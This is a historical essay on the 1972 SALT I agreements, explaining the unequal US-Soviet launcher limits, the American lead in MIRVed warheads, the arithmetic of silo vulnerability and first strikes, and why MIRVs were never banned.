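# SALT I's unequal missile limits, the American lead in multiple warheads, and the comparison with AI

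## What did the 1972 agreement limit, and what did it leave free?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over the nuclear weapons that each could use to strike the other's homeland. The first round, SALT I, began in November 1969 and ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed two agreements. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with over a third more than the United States. The United States had more nuclear warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

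### The talks and the weapons

According to the official American narrative of the negotiations, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States first proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964. President Lyndon Johnson had Soviet agreement to talks by July 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, under Nixon, and from April 1970 alternated between Vienna and Helsinki. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation throughout, opposite Vladimir Semenov. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, settled the final numbers directly with the Soviet leadership in separate talks in the Kremlin.

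For a long time the Soviet side wanted to limit only missile defences and leave offensive weapons for later. The Americans would not agree to limit defences while offensive forces kept growing. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise: a permanent treaty on defences, together with "certain limitations" on offensive weapons while talks on a fuller agreement continued. The talks therefore produced two documents, a treaty on missile defences of unlimited duration and an agreement on offensive weapons with "interim" in its title.

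A glossary from the US National Academies defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. Long-range bombers were the third means of delivering nuclear weapons. A warhead is one nuclear weapon for one target. It travels in a reentry vehicle, so many sources count "RVs" instead of warheads. Some missiles carry several warheads and send each to a different target, an arrangement known as MIRV, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can lift. The Interim Agreement's terms mostly concern launchers, the silos or submarine tubes from which missiles are fired.

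### The ABM Treaty in outline

Secretary of State William Rogers explained both accords to Nixon, article by article, in a report of 10 June 1972. According to the report (State Department, 1972), the treaty barred both countries from building a nationwide defence against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, to prevent either country from joining them into the beginnings of a national system. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences, even for testing.

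This required the United States to abandon a site already under construction in Montana. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the two countries later halved the allowance to 100 interceptors each, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002.

The Americans tied the freeze on offensive weapons to the ABM Treaty in a formal statement on 9 May 1972. Smith told the Soviet delegation that if no fuller agreement on offensive weapons followed within five years, that could be grounds for the United States to leave the treaty. The freeze was meant to be temporary, until a fuller agreement replaced it.

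### The Interim Agreement, article by article

FAS also keeps the text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), with its Protocol and the statements the two delegations exchanged. The agreement has eight articles, most of them a sentence or two long.

Under Article I, neither side could start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. An agreed statement let each side finish silos under active construction on the day of signature. The freeze also stopped either country from moving its launchers, since any relocated silo would be a new one. It did not cover test and training launchers, though the parties agreed not to increase their number significantly.

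Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types first deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The United States was worried about the SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet force, and the ban limited launchers for such missiles to those already operational or under construction. The two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant, so the United States recorded its own definition in a unilateral statement. They did agree that silos would not grow by more than 10–15 percent during modernization.

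Article III covered submarines, and the Protocol set the numbers. The United States could have up to 710 SLBM launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. For each launcher above a base level of 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, the country had to retire an older one, either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. Dismantling had to begin when the replacement submarine started sea trials.

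Article IV allowed each side to modernize and replace its missiles and launchers, subject to the agreement's other provisions. According to the State Department report to Nixon, the United States could therefore keep converting existing silos to take Minuteman III and existing submarine tubes to take Poseidon. Both missiles carried multiple warheads. The Soviet Union could make similar conversions once it had such missiles.

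Under Article V, each side would verify the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. Article VI sent questions of compliance to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and Article VII committed the parties to keep negotiating. Under Article VIII, the agreement would last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972.

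### The numbers

Neither these articles nor the Protocol gives a total for ICBMs. Article I stops new construction but doesn't state the existing number. The commonly quoted figures, 1,054 American launchers and 1,618 Soviet ones, come from the report to Nixon. The Soviet figure there is an American estimate, "about 1,618", which includes silos still under construction. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, written after the agreement, put the permitted number at 91 more than the Soviet Union then had.

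The submarine figures in the table below come from the Protocol, and the ICBM figures at signing come from the report to Nixon. The totals are simple sums, and the last two rows assume that each side retires ICBM launchers rather than submarine tubes to make room for new SLBMs.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at signing | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
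| **Total at signing** | **1,710** | **2,358** |
| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Older launchers to retire to reach the SLBM ceiling | 54 | 210 |
| ICBM launchers left after those retirements | 1,000 | 1,408 |
| **Total at the SLBM ceiling** | **1,710** | **2,358** |

Trading old launchers for new ones, as the agreement allows, does not change either side's total, so the Soviet margin stays at 648 launchers, or 38 percent. Comparing the two best-known Soviet figures, 1,618 plus 950, with 1,054 plus 710 counts the traded launchers twice and inflates the margin to 46 percent (2,568 against 1,764). Most of the margin at signing was on land, where the Soviet Union was ahead by 564.

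Secondary accounts do not always agree on the figures. *SALT II*, the Defense Department's official history of the period, gives the United States 744 SLBMs, but the figure in the Protocol is 710.

The negotiation over the Soviet base level of 740 shows how little the two sides had told each other. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for 25 May 1972, Kissinger was still arguing over what the number included the day before the signing. The Soviet negotiators had claimed 48 modern submarines, while the Americans believed there were 41 to 43. Kissinger wanted the baseline to include the old boats as well, so that the Soviet Union would have to scrap something for each new launcher it added. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, agreed that 740 covered launchers on every nuclear-powered submarine, including the early boats that the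 Americans called the H-class. He would not include the diesel-powered G-class, which carried some 60 or 70 missiles. The Protocol includes the compromise Kissinger proposed, that any modern missile placed on any submarine would count against the ceiling.

The total of 2,358 therefore leaves out a few dozen obsolete launchers and slightly undercounts what the Soviet Union had. The trade-in rule seems to have worked. In June 1979, the Soviet delegation declared 950 SLBM launchers and 1,398 ICBM launchers, the latter ten fewer than the 1,408 in the table. FAS (1979) reproduces these figures with the SALT II documents.

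### Why launchers were the unit

The agreement counted silos and launch tubes, largely because each side could see them, even though the warheads do the damage.

By 1972 the United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit for over a decade. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, CORONA satellites covered huge areas at low resolution to find sites, and GAMBIT satellites then took detailed pictures of a few of them. ICBM complexes are large and slow to build, and American analysts trusted the satellite coverage enough to state flatly in a 1968 intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new ones in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any new complex. In a 1972 speech, CIA director Richard Helms called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT."

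Missiles were harder to count than their silos. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, a critic's account, points out that a satellite camera cannot see through a factory roof, that the Soviets often moved finished missiles at night, and that cloud frequently covered their main missile works. The Soviet government would not supply the figures.

Warheads were even harder to count. Lowenthal (1982) explained in *The START Proposal*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that once a missile is in its launcher, there is no sure way to tell how many warheads it carries without physically inspecting it. He doubted that the Soviet Union would accept such inspection and was not certain that the United States would either. In 1972 the parties had not agreed on even a rule for counting warheads. They adopted one in the SALT II treaty of 1979, presuming that a missile carried the largest number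 of warheads with which its owner had tested it. The rule is workable but crude. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but said that it deployed the missile with three, so 550 of them carried 1,650 warheads by the American statement and 3,850 at the tested maximum.

Lowenthal says that the choice of launchers reflected the limits of monitoring "in part". Verification explains why the negotiators measured missile forces by counting launchers, but it does not explain everything they left out. Bombers, for example, were left out even though they can be seen on airfields.

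The satellites' operators were also less confident in them than the negotiators were. The Space Review quotes an officer of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, on the need to "temper the optimism" about what they could do. This is a reason for some caution about the whole arrangement, though less about silos than about anything smaller.

### What stayed outside

Among the agreement's omissions, mobile ICBMs fit the verification explanation best. Neither side had any in 1972. The United States wanted to ban them because moving missiles are hard to count, but the Soviet Union refused, and Smith withdrew the proposal on 20 May. He warned on the record that the United States would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this did not bind the Soviet Union.

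The agreement also left out long-range bombers, in which the United States had the lead. It did not limit what the negotiators called forward-based systems either, chiefly American aircraft in Europe or on carriers that could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. These had caused one of the first disputes of the talks. The Soviet side proposed to call "strategic" any weapon that could hit the other's homeland, which would have included the American aircraft but not the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The United States insisted on counting only intercontinental weapons, arguing that its aircraft were there to protect its allies from those missiles, and it prevailed in the Interim Agreement.

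On 17 May Semenov stated for the Soviet Union that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, and that if the allies added to their fleets, the Soviet Union could add to its own. He described the submarine terms as only partial compensation for the American advantage, above all in submarine bases overseas. Smith rejected the claim on 24 May, and both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. The 38 percent margin therefore covers only the launchers that both sides had agreed to count, while the Soviet government maintained that the relevant balance also included allied submarines and American bases overseas.

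The agreement did not limit the accuracy or total throw-weight of the missiles inside the permitted launchers, and each side could put as many warheads on a missile as it would carry. In May 1972 the United States was already refitting its silos and submarines for missiles with multiple warheads.

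## How did multiple warheads make up for fewer launchers?

Until 1970 every American ICBM delivered one warhead to one target, so the number of launchers was a fair measure of how many targets the land-based force could hit. With MIRVs, each missile could carry several warheads aimed at different targets, so 1,710 American launchers could threaten far more than 1,710 targets. Whether this made up for the Soviet margin of 648 launchers depends on what the warheads had to destroy and how long the Soviet Union would go without MIRVs of its own.

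### From booster to target

A long-range missile fires its engines for only the first few minutes of flight. The warhead then coasts for thousands of miles, and its speed and direction at release determine where it lands. A missile that releases its payload when the engines stop can therefore aim at only one place.

A MIRVed missile carries a small vehicle called the "bus" on top of its booster. The bus has its own guidance system and engine. After the last booster stage burns out and falls away, the bus adjusts its course toward the first target and releases a warhead. It then changes its speed and direction slightly to aim at the second target and releases another. Slight changes are enough because each warhead still has so far to coast. The bus's fuel limits how far apart the targets can be, and the area it can reach is called its "footprint". The bus can also send two warheads to the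 same target along different paths, or release chaff to confuse defending radars.

*MIRV* (Buchonnet, 1976), a secret history written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the concept to 1962. Its forerunner was a space rocket called Able-Star, which released several satellites from a single platform in April 1960. The Pentagon authorized MIRV development in 1965, but the Minuteman II could not lift enough to make multiple warheads worthwhile. The Air Force needed a larger third stage, and the missile with that stage became Minuteman III.

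The United States wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and partly because it had more targets than missiles. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the programme, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, as saying that planners found in 1961–62 that they had more aim points than Minuteman missiles. According to the study, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also used MIRV to resist his generals' demands for more ICBMs. Some Air Force officers opposed MIRV because they wanted larger warheads on more missiles. The United States had therefore chosen warheads over launchers years before it negotiated with the Soviet Union about either.

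The first ten Minuteman IIIs became operational in June 1970, according to Buchonnet. The enthusiasts' site *Minuteman Missile Nuclear Warheads* dates the first full squadron, at Minot in North Dakota, to 29 December 1970. Each missile carried two or three warheads, usually three, of about 200 kilotons each. The submarine-launched Poseidon missile followed in 1971, with ten to fourteen warheads of about 50 kilotons each. A Poseidon submarine had 16 missile tubes, so it carried 160 warheads at ten per missile.

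The Soviet Union also had missiles with multiple warheads in 1972, but it could not aim the warheads separately. In this arrangement, called MRV for multiple reentry vehicle, the warheads fall in a fixed pattern around a single aim point. Time compared the effect to pellets from a shotgun. A cluster does more damage to a city than one large bomb of the same weight and gives a defence more objects to shoot at, but it can attack only one target. The American Polaris A-3, Poseidon's predecessor, worked the same way.

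American officials sometimes disagreed about whether the Soviet clusters were so crude. In 1969, while trying to win support for a missile defence system, Nixon told reporters that the three warheads of the Soviet SS-9 had landed in a pattern resembling the layout of Minuteman silos. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported both his claim and the view of his Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Soviet Union could not yet launch MIRVs. Later testimony supported Laird. In March 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the three-warhead SS-9 had failed to demonstrate a MIRV capability in its tests, and that he had no conclusive evidence of an operational Soviet MIRV. NATO's *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973) reprints his statement and includes tables of both countries' forces from the International Institute for Strategic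 Studies.

### 5,900 against 3,700

On 7 June 1972, less than two weeks after the signing, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig defended the agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig explained that the 1,710 permitted American missiles meant about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Each American launcher would carry an average of 3.5 warheads, and each of the 2,358 Soviet launchers 1.6.

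The table below uses Moorer's figures to check the American total. The first pair of columns uses his count of the missiles associated with the agreement, including those still under conversion. The second pair shows the force the Pentagon planned to have by mid-1976. Each warhead total is the number of missiles multiplied by the number of warheads on each, counting ten per Poseidon.

| Missile | Warheads each | Launchers, 1972 | Warheads, 1972 | Launchers, planned 1976 | Warheads, planned 1976 |
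|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 1 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Minuteman I | 1 | 260 | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Minuteman II | 1 | 510 | 510 | 450 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | 3 | 230 | 690 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Polaris A-2 | 1 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| Polaris A-3 | 3 (one target) | 208 | 624 | 160 | 480 |
| Poseidon | 10 | 320 | 3,200 | 496 | 4,960 |
| **Total** | | **1,710** | **5,466** | **1,710** | **7,594** |

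Haig's 5,900 lies between the two totals. The same arithmetic gives about 5,700 for July 1973, when 350 Minuteman IIIs were in place, so his figure is probably for the permitted force partway through its conversion, a year or more after the signing. It could also be for the 1972 force if he assumed slightly more than eleven warheads on each Poseidon. Either way, it covers only missiles and is too high for the force that was ready to fire in May 1972, when some of the submarines in the table were still in the shipyard.

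The Soviet figure of 3,700 is harder to explain. One warhead on each of 2,358 launchers makes only 2,358, and Moorer said that no operational Soviet submarine missile carried more than one. To reach 3,700, all 313 of the heavy launchers and some 360 of the lighter ICBMs would have needed clusters of three, but the Soviet Union was still flight-testing a cluster for its main light missile. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* counted 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 submarine launchers in operation on 1 October 1972, which would mean little more than 2,000 missile warheads if few of them carried clusters. Haig may have been including clusters still to come, or bombs on aircraft. If he was wrong, he overstated the Soviet total, and the American lead in 1972 was larger than he told Reagan.

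But the lead would last only as long as Soviet missiles carried few warheads. An average of 2.5 warheads on each of the 2,358 Soviet launchers would have matched the 5,900 American warheads. Three on each, the number Minuteman III carried, would have been more than enough. If the American force grew to the 7,594 warheads planned for 1976, the Soviet Union would need an average of 3.2 per launcher to match it.

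The United States also had room to add more warheads. According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a secret 1972 paper on how to defend the agreements, it could put nearly 1,000 more on the rest of the Minuteman force, and 1,500 to 2,000 more on submarines if it accepted a shorter missile range. If the United States had added them all, the Soviet Union would have needed an average of more than four warheads per launcher to catch up. These additions could postpone the crossing point, at some cost, but could not remove it while the Soviet Union had more launchers to fill.

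### What a smaller warhead can destroy

The SS-9's single warhead of 20 to 25 megatons was at least 400 times as powerful as a 50-kiloton Poseidon warhead, a difference that a simple count of warheads ignores. The difference in the area they could destroy was much smaller. A blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it flattens buildings grows only with the cube root of the yield. The area destroyed grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the yield raised to the power 2/3. A bomb eight times as powerful flattens buildings up to twice as far away and destroys four times the area.

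This rule favours dividing a payload among several warheads. If a one-megaton warhead scores 1, a 200-kiloton warhead scores 0.2^(2/3), or 0.34, and the three on a Minuteman III together score 1.03. Those three total only 600 kilotons, but they devastate as much ground as a one-megaton bomb and can hit three different places.

Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, gave Congress a more extreme example in 1967. He compared ten 50-kiloton warheads, in effect a Poseidon load, with a single ten-megaton warhead. The ten small warheads would devastate less than a third as much ground by the area rule. Yet Nitze calculated, as *The Origin of MIRV* recounts, that they would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected military sites. One fairly small warhead is enough to destroy an airfield, and most of a ten-megaton blast would fall on the countryside around it. He put the advantage against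 hardened silos much lower, at 1.2 to 1.7 times.

Analysts add up these scores across a whole force to get its "equivalent megatonnage", or EMT. The briefing notes claimed American superiority in both warheads and EMT. Moorer conceded that the Soviet Union was far ahead in plain megatons, which is compatible with the claim because EMT gives less weight to very large bombs. But the claim does not hold for missiles alone. By the published yields that NATO reprints, all 1,710 American missiles of 1972 come to about 2,300 equivalent megatons. The 313 heavy Soviet launchers, at 20 megatons each, come to roughly the same without counting the other 2,045. The briefing notes must therefore have included the bombers.

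### The bomber margin

The United States was plainly ahead in heavy bombers. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* give it about 450 B-52s against about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Some of the Soviet aircraft were tankers, used to refuel others in flight. The London institute put the number of tankers at about 50, which would leave about 140 aircraft that could attack. This explains why Time gave the American advantage as three to one.

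Adding the 450 American and 190 Soviet bombers to the missile launchers gives the United States 2,160 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 2,548, which reduces the Soviet margin from 38 percent to 18 percent. Each bomber could also carry several weapons. The Air Force planned to equip about 280 of the B-52s with a new short-range attack missile, the SRAM, which had a range of up to 100 miles. A bomber could hold as many as 20, but the planned stock of 1,500 was only enough for about five per aircraft. The 5,900 figure doesn't include any of these weapons.

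But a bomber takes hours to arrive and has to get through air defences, which neither agreement limited. The Soviet Union had about 10,000 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles and the United States about 500. A B-52 was therefore less certain to deliver its weapons than a missile, particularly once the ABM Treaty had almost ruled out effective defence against missiles. The SRAM was meant to narrow this difference by letting crews attack from outside the range of some defences.

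### Hitting a silo

Airfields and factories are "soft" targets, and a near miss will destroy them. A missile silo is a concrete shaft built to withstand enormous pressure, so a warhead has to land very close. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If r is the distance at which a given warhead can destroy a given silo, and c is the CEP, then the chance that one warhead succeeds is

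P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Halving the CEP doubles r/c and so quadruples the exponent. Getting the same improvement from a bigger bomb requires doubling r, which takes eight times the yield because r grows with the cube root of yield. Better guidance is therefore a much more efficient way to destroy silos than greater explosive power, provided that a country's engineers can build it.

*The Origin of MIRV* cites a calculation by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball. A 50-kiloton warhead with a CEP of an eighth of a mile has about a 62 percent chance of destroying a target hardened to 300 pounds per square inch. Three such warheads raise the chance to 95 percent, because the target survives only if all three fail, and 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38 is about 0.05. The calculation assumes that the warheads arrive and work, and that the first explosion does not wreck the ones behind it, a problem planners came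 to call fratricide.

The table extends Ball's case using the formula above. Time gave accuracies of a quarter mile for American missiles and half a mile for Soviet ones, which are treated here as CEPs. The yields come from the London institute's tables and the missile survey that NATO reprinted beside them. The percentages after the first row are calculated estimates, and harder silos would lower all of them.

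| Warhead | CEP | Chance of destroying a 300-psi silo |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons (Ball's case) | 1/8 mile | 62% |
| 50 kilotons | 1/4 mile | 21% |
| 400 kilotons | 1/4 mile | 62% |
| 200 kilotons, one of Minuteman III's three | 1/4 mile | 46% |
| 4.5 megatons, one of three on an SS-9 | 1/2 mile | 70% |
| 25 megatons, single SS-9 warhead | 1/2 mile | 98% |

The first three rows illustrate the eightfold rule, since a warhead with twice the CEP needs 400 kilotons instead of 50 to do the same job. The last rows show what the Soviet Union gained from its enormous warheads. Time wrote that three SS-9s were needed to hit the same targets as one Minuteman III, which is correct as a count of separate targets. But three SS-9s attacking three silos would almost certainly destroy them all, while one Minuteman III would probably destroy one or two.

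Most of the warheads in the American lead were also unsuited to destroying missile silos. Poseidon accounts for 3,200 of the 5,466 warheads in the 1972 column, and Moorer told the Senate that no American submarine missile then in service could attack hard targets effectively. *The Origin of MIRV* rightly points out that submarine missiles were still useful against more than cities, since there were hundreds of airfields, radars and bases to aim at. The lead in warheads gave the United States far better coverage of such targets, but not the ability to destroy the Soviet missile force in its silos, which would have required either better accuracy or more powerful warheads.

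### How the offset could reverse

In 1972 each SS-9 could attack only one target. Moorer considered the single-warhead SS-9 the only Soviet ICBM able to destroy silos, and he did not think there were enough of them to endanger the Minuteman force. MIRVs would let each missile attack several targets, because a missile that could lift a 25-megaton bomb could instead lift many smaller ones.

Time put the Soviet advantage in throw-weight at up to 120 percent, while Senator Henry Jackson, the agreement's leading critic, spoke of a four-to-one American disadvantage in payload, according to the State Department's record of his statement. By either estimate, the Soviet Union had more lifting capacity to divide among warheads. Time quoted the Harvard scientist Paul Doty's remark that hawks argued from throw-weight and doves from warheads. Warhead counts measured the forces as they were, while throw-weight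 indicated what they could become after a few years of Soviet testing.

According to Kieninger, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency projected in 1969 that the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on the SS-9 by 1978. Eight on each of the 313 heavy launchers makes 2,504, and one on each remaining launcher brings the total to 4,549, still short of 5,900. But if 676 of the nearly 1,100 lighter modern ICBMs also carried three each, the Soviet Union would match that number without building new launchers or changing its submarine missiles.

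Moorer considered the same possibility in 1973. He expected the United States to keep its lead for another five years, but said the Soviet Union could narrow it considerably and had the payload to overtake. James Schlesinger, who became Defense Secretary later that year, put less value on the lead. According to the Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, he told Kissinger that "MIRV's are a lot of crap" if the missiles carrying them lacked accuracy and throw-weight. He was right about attacks on silos, but the claim was too sweeping because Poseidon could destroy soft targets.

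### The reward for striking first

Accurate MIRVs in silos create a danger regardless of which country is ahead. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 62 percent chance of destroying a missile in its silo, as in Ball's example. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires 500 missiles destroys about 310 of its opponent's. It then has 500 missiles left against about 690, so attacking has worsened its position.

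If every missile instead carries three warheads, the same 500 missiles carry 1,500, enough to send two at half the silos and one at the rest. They destroy about 738 silos. The attacker still has 500 missiles with 1,500 warheads, while the defender has 262 missiles with fewer than 800. By this count, attacking first now gives an advantage, and each country knows that the other can make the same calculation. In a crisis, both have a reason to fire before their missiles are destroyed. Kieninger quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who called the MIRVed missile in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

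This worried the Americans in particular because Soviet missiles were larger. Under the 1969 projection, Soviet heavy missiles alone would have carried 2,504 warheads, more than two for each of the 1,054 American silos. The Department of Defense history concludes that a couple of hundred accurate MIRVed missiles with large throw-weights could have wiped out the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Buchonnet acknowledged that Soviet leaders, in turn, might see the American programme as preparation for a first strike, although the 1,650 warheads planned for Minuteman III came to only about one per Soviet silo.

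Buchonnet also listed the argument that MIRVs help a country retaliate, since the few missiles that survive an attack can do more with three warheads each than with one. But he counted it as an inherent disadvantage that a country relying on MIRVs needs fewer silos, which leaves its enemy fewer targets to hit. He mentioned making the missiles mobile as a remedy, by rail, road, water or air. The United States already had mobile MIRVs in its submarines. Even if an attack destroyed every American silo, Soviet planners had to expect retaliation from the Poseidon submarines then at sea, each with about 160 warheads.

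## Why were multiple warheads not banned or limited?

Long before any MIRV had flown, critics saw the danger that MIRVs would reward a first strike. Potter (1977) traces the argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that worked for the Pentagon. But outsiders could check a ban on MIRVs only while the missiles were still being tested, and the United States expected to finish its tests in June 1970. In April of that year it offered the Soviet Union a ban, but Moscow refused the terms and proposed others that Washington would not accept. Historians still disagree about whether the White House wanted its own offer to succeed.

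### What MIRVs were for

In public, the Pentagon defended MIRVs mainly as an answer to Soviet missile defences. John Foster, its research director, made this case to a House subcommittee in the summer of 1969. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) records that the United States had first planned to get past the defences with clusters of warheads. But the Soviet interceptors, known as Galosh, had warheads in the megaton range, and a single explosion might destroy a whole cluster. MIRVs would fly too far apart for one explosion to destroy them all. Estimates for fitting them to the American force ranged from $10 billion to $20 billion.

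Critics told the subcommittee that existing American missiles could already overwhelm the Soviet defences, and that if the Soviet Union enlarged those defences, the United States would have time for a less provocative response, such as more submarines. Foster considered the American MIRV stabilizing because it preserved the ability to retaliate, and a MIRVed SS-9 destabilizing because it threatened Minuteman silos. His distinction holds only if American warheads cannot destroy Soviet silos, but the subcommittee noted that Pentagon officials had talked of making Poseidon accurate enough to destroy hard targets.

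In private, the military's main reason for MIRVs was the number of targets. *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, a June 1969 record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that Nixon asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, why MIRVs were important. Wheeler answered, "Targets." A treaty against missile defences would remove Foster's reason for MIRVs but not Wheeler's.

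The two reasons were still hard to reconcile in March 1974, nearly two years after the ABM Treaty. In testimony that the Stimson Center reproduces, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that the United States did not need MIRVs, and would not deploy them, if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. He defended research on them as insurance against a Soviet breach of the treaty. But Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, had already been in service for almost four years.

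### Why a ban could not wait

Other countries' radars and satellites can observe part of a missile test, including the release of several warheads, but they cannot count the warheads on a missile in its silo. According to Kieninger, an American intelligence estimate of July 1968 recognized both facts. A ban on testing might therefore be enforceable from a distance, while a ban on deployment would require inspectors to look inside the missiles.

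The House subcommittee called the end of testing the "point of no return". If one country had tested a MIRV enough to trust it, its rival would have to assume that the weapon was being deployed, and would respond accordingly. A promise not to deploy would then be worth little without inspection.

The first American test took place on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of Minuteman and planned 21 more for the following year. In October 1969 the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either country had passed the point of no return, but concluded that the opportunity was "fast slipping away".

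In January 1967, State Department experts under President Johnson proposed a ban on testing new weapons, including MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs insisted that such a ban would need inspectors on Soviet soil. Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, came to favour a MIRV ban, but they kept it out of their plans for the talks to avoid a fight with the military. They instructed the delegation only to refer any Soviet proposal to halt MIRV testing to Washington. Then the invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the talks. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who helped draft the 1967 proposal, later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have been ready to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences. The instructions are consistent with his view, but they didn't commit the administration to proposing a ban.

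The Soviet Union might have evaded even a ban on testing. Witnesses told the subcommittee that it could release only one warhead from a MIRVed missile, hide a test in clouds of radar-confusing chaff, or fire from deep inside its territory, where American sensors would detect only part of the flight. Wheeler suggested that the Soviet Union could test the system on a shorter-range missile. The subcommittee therefore wanted further agreements on how both countries would conduct missile launches. Most of its witnesses also wanted to ban tests of simple clusters, since these were hard to tell from MIRV tests.

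According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, opponents of a ban also objected that the Soviet Union might already have tested MIRVs on the SS-9. If so, a halt would have preserved a Soviet weapon while stopping the American one. But Foster, who took the Soviet programme seriously, told the subcommittee that he knew nobody in the intelligence community who believed the Soviet tests were complete. Moorer's 1973 testimony on the SS-9 tests also makes the objection look weak in hindsight.

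### Stop Where We Are

In May 1969, Gerard Smith, Nixon's new arms control director, proposed that both countries adopt a plan called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen the numbers of missile launchers and bombers, stopped further deployment of missile and air defences, and banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and tests of new reentry vehicles. Laboratory research and test firings of existing missiles could have continued.

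Smith argued that the freeze would protect the American deterrent. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for 19 June 1969, his paper estimated that 79 percent of American land-based ICBMs would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze, compared with 44 percent without any agreement. Out of 1,054 missiles, that is about 830 survivors rather than about 460. William Hyland of Kissinger's staff objected that Safeguard, Nixon's planned missile defence, could raise the lower figure.

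Major General Royal Allison presented the Joint Chiefs' objections at the same meeting. He said a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. He also said that bombers and air defences were hard to define, and that a limit on aircraft would not limit the missiles they carried. He doubted that the newest verification methods were ready, and he saw no good solution to the Soviet advantage in throw-weight.

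Smith answered that arms control made no sense if it could not control technology, and that the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests had already controlled it. He thought a freeze on bombers would favour the United States, which had more of them. A ban on new tests would also restrict what the Soviet Union could do with its throw-weight.

The intelligence agencies mostly supported Gerard Smith on verification. R. Jack Smith of the CIA confirmed that they considered a comprehensive freeze the easiest agreement to monitor, because any new deployment or test would be suspicious. Under a partial agreement, analysts would have to work out whether each new activity was permitted. Gerard Smith remarked that the people who would monitor an agreement were confident, while those without that responsibility saw problems.

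Laurence Lynn, also on Kissinger's staff, saw a disadvantage in such a strict freeze. With its own programmes stopped, the United States would worry about even minor Soviet activity and could not respond without breaking the agreement. He imagined Soviet engineers running tests to fix a fault in the SS-9 and improving its accuracy in the process, and asked whether Washington would abandon the whole agreement over that. This was a stronger objection than Allison's claim that technology should be left alone, because it applied even if the satellites worked perfectly.

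Smith made his best-known argument for a broad agreement on 17 July, when he warned that if an agreement leaves some weapons uncontrolled, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool yourself that you have achieved something (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*). He added that any agreement would recognize the Soviet Union as an equal, and that the United States should get more in return than a freeze on ICBMs. Kissinger, who chaired the meeting, repeated the point about permitted channels in his summary, so he clearly understood it three years before he completed an agreement that froze launchers but did not limit warheads.

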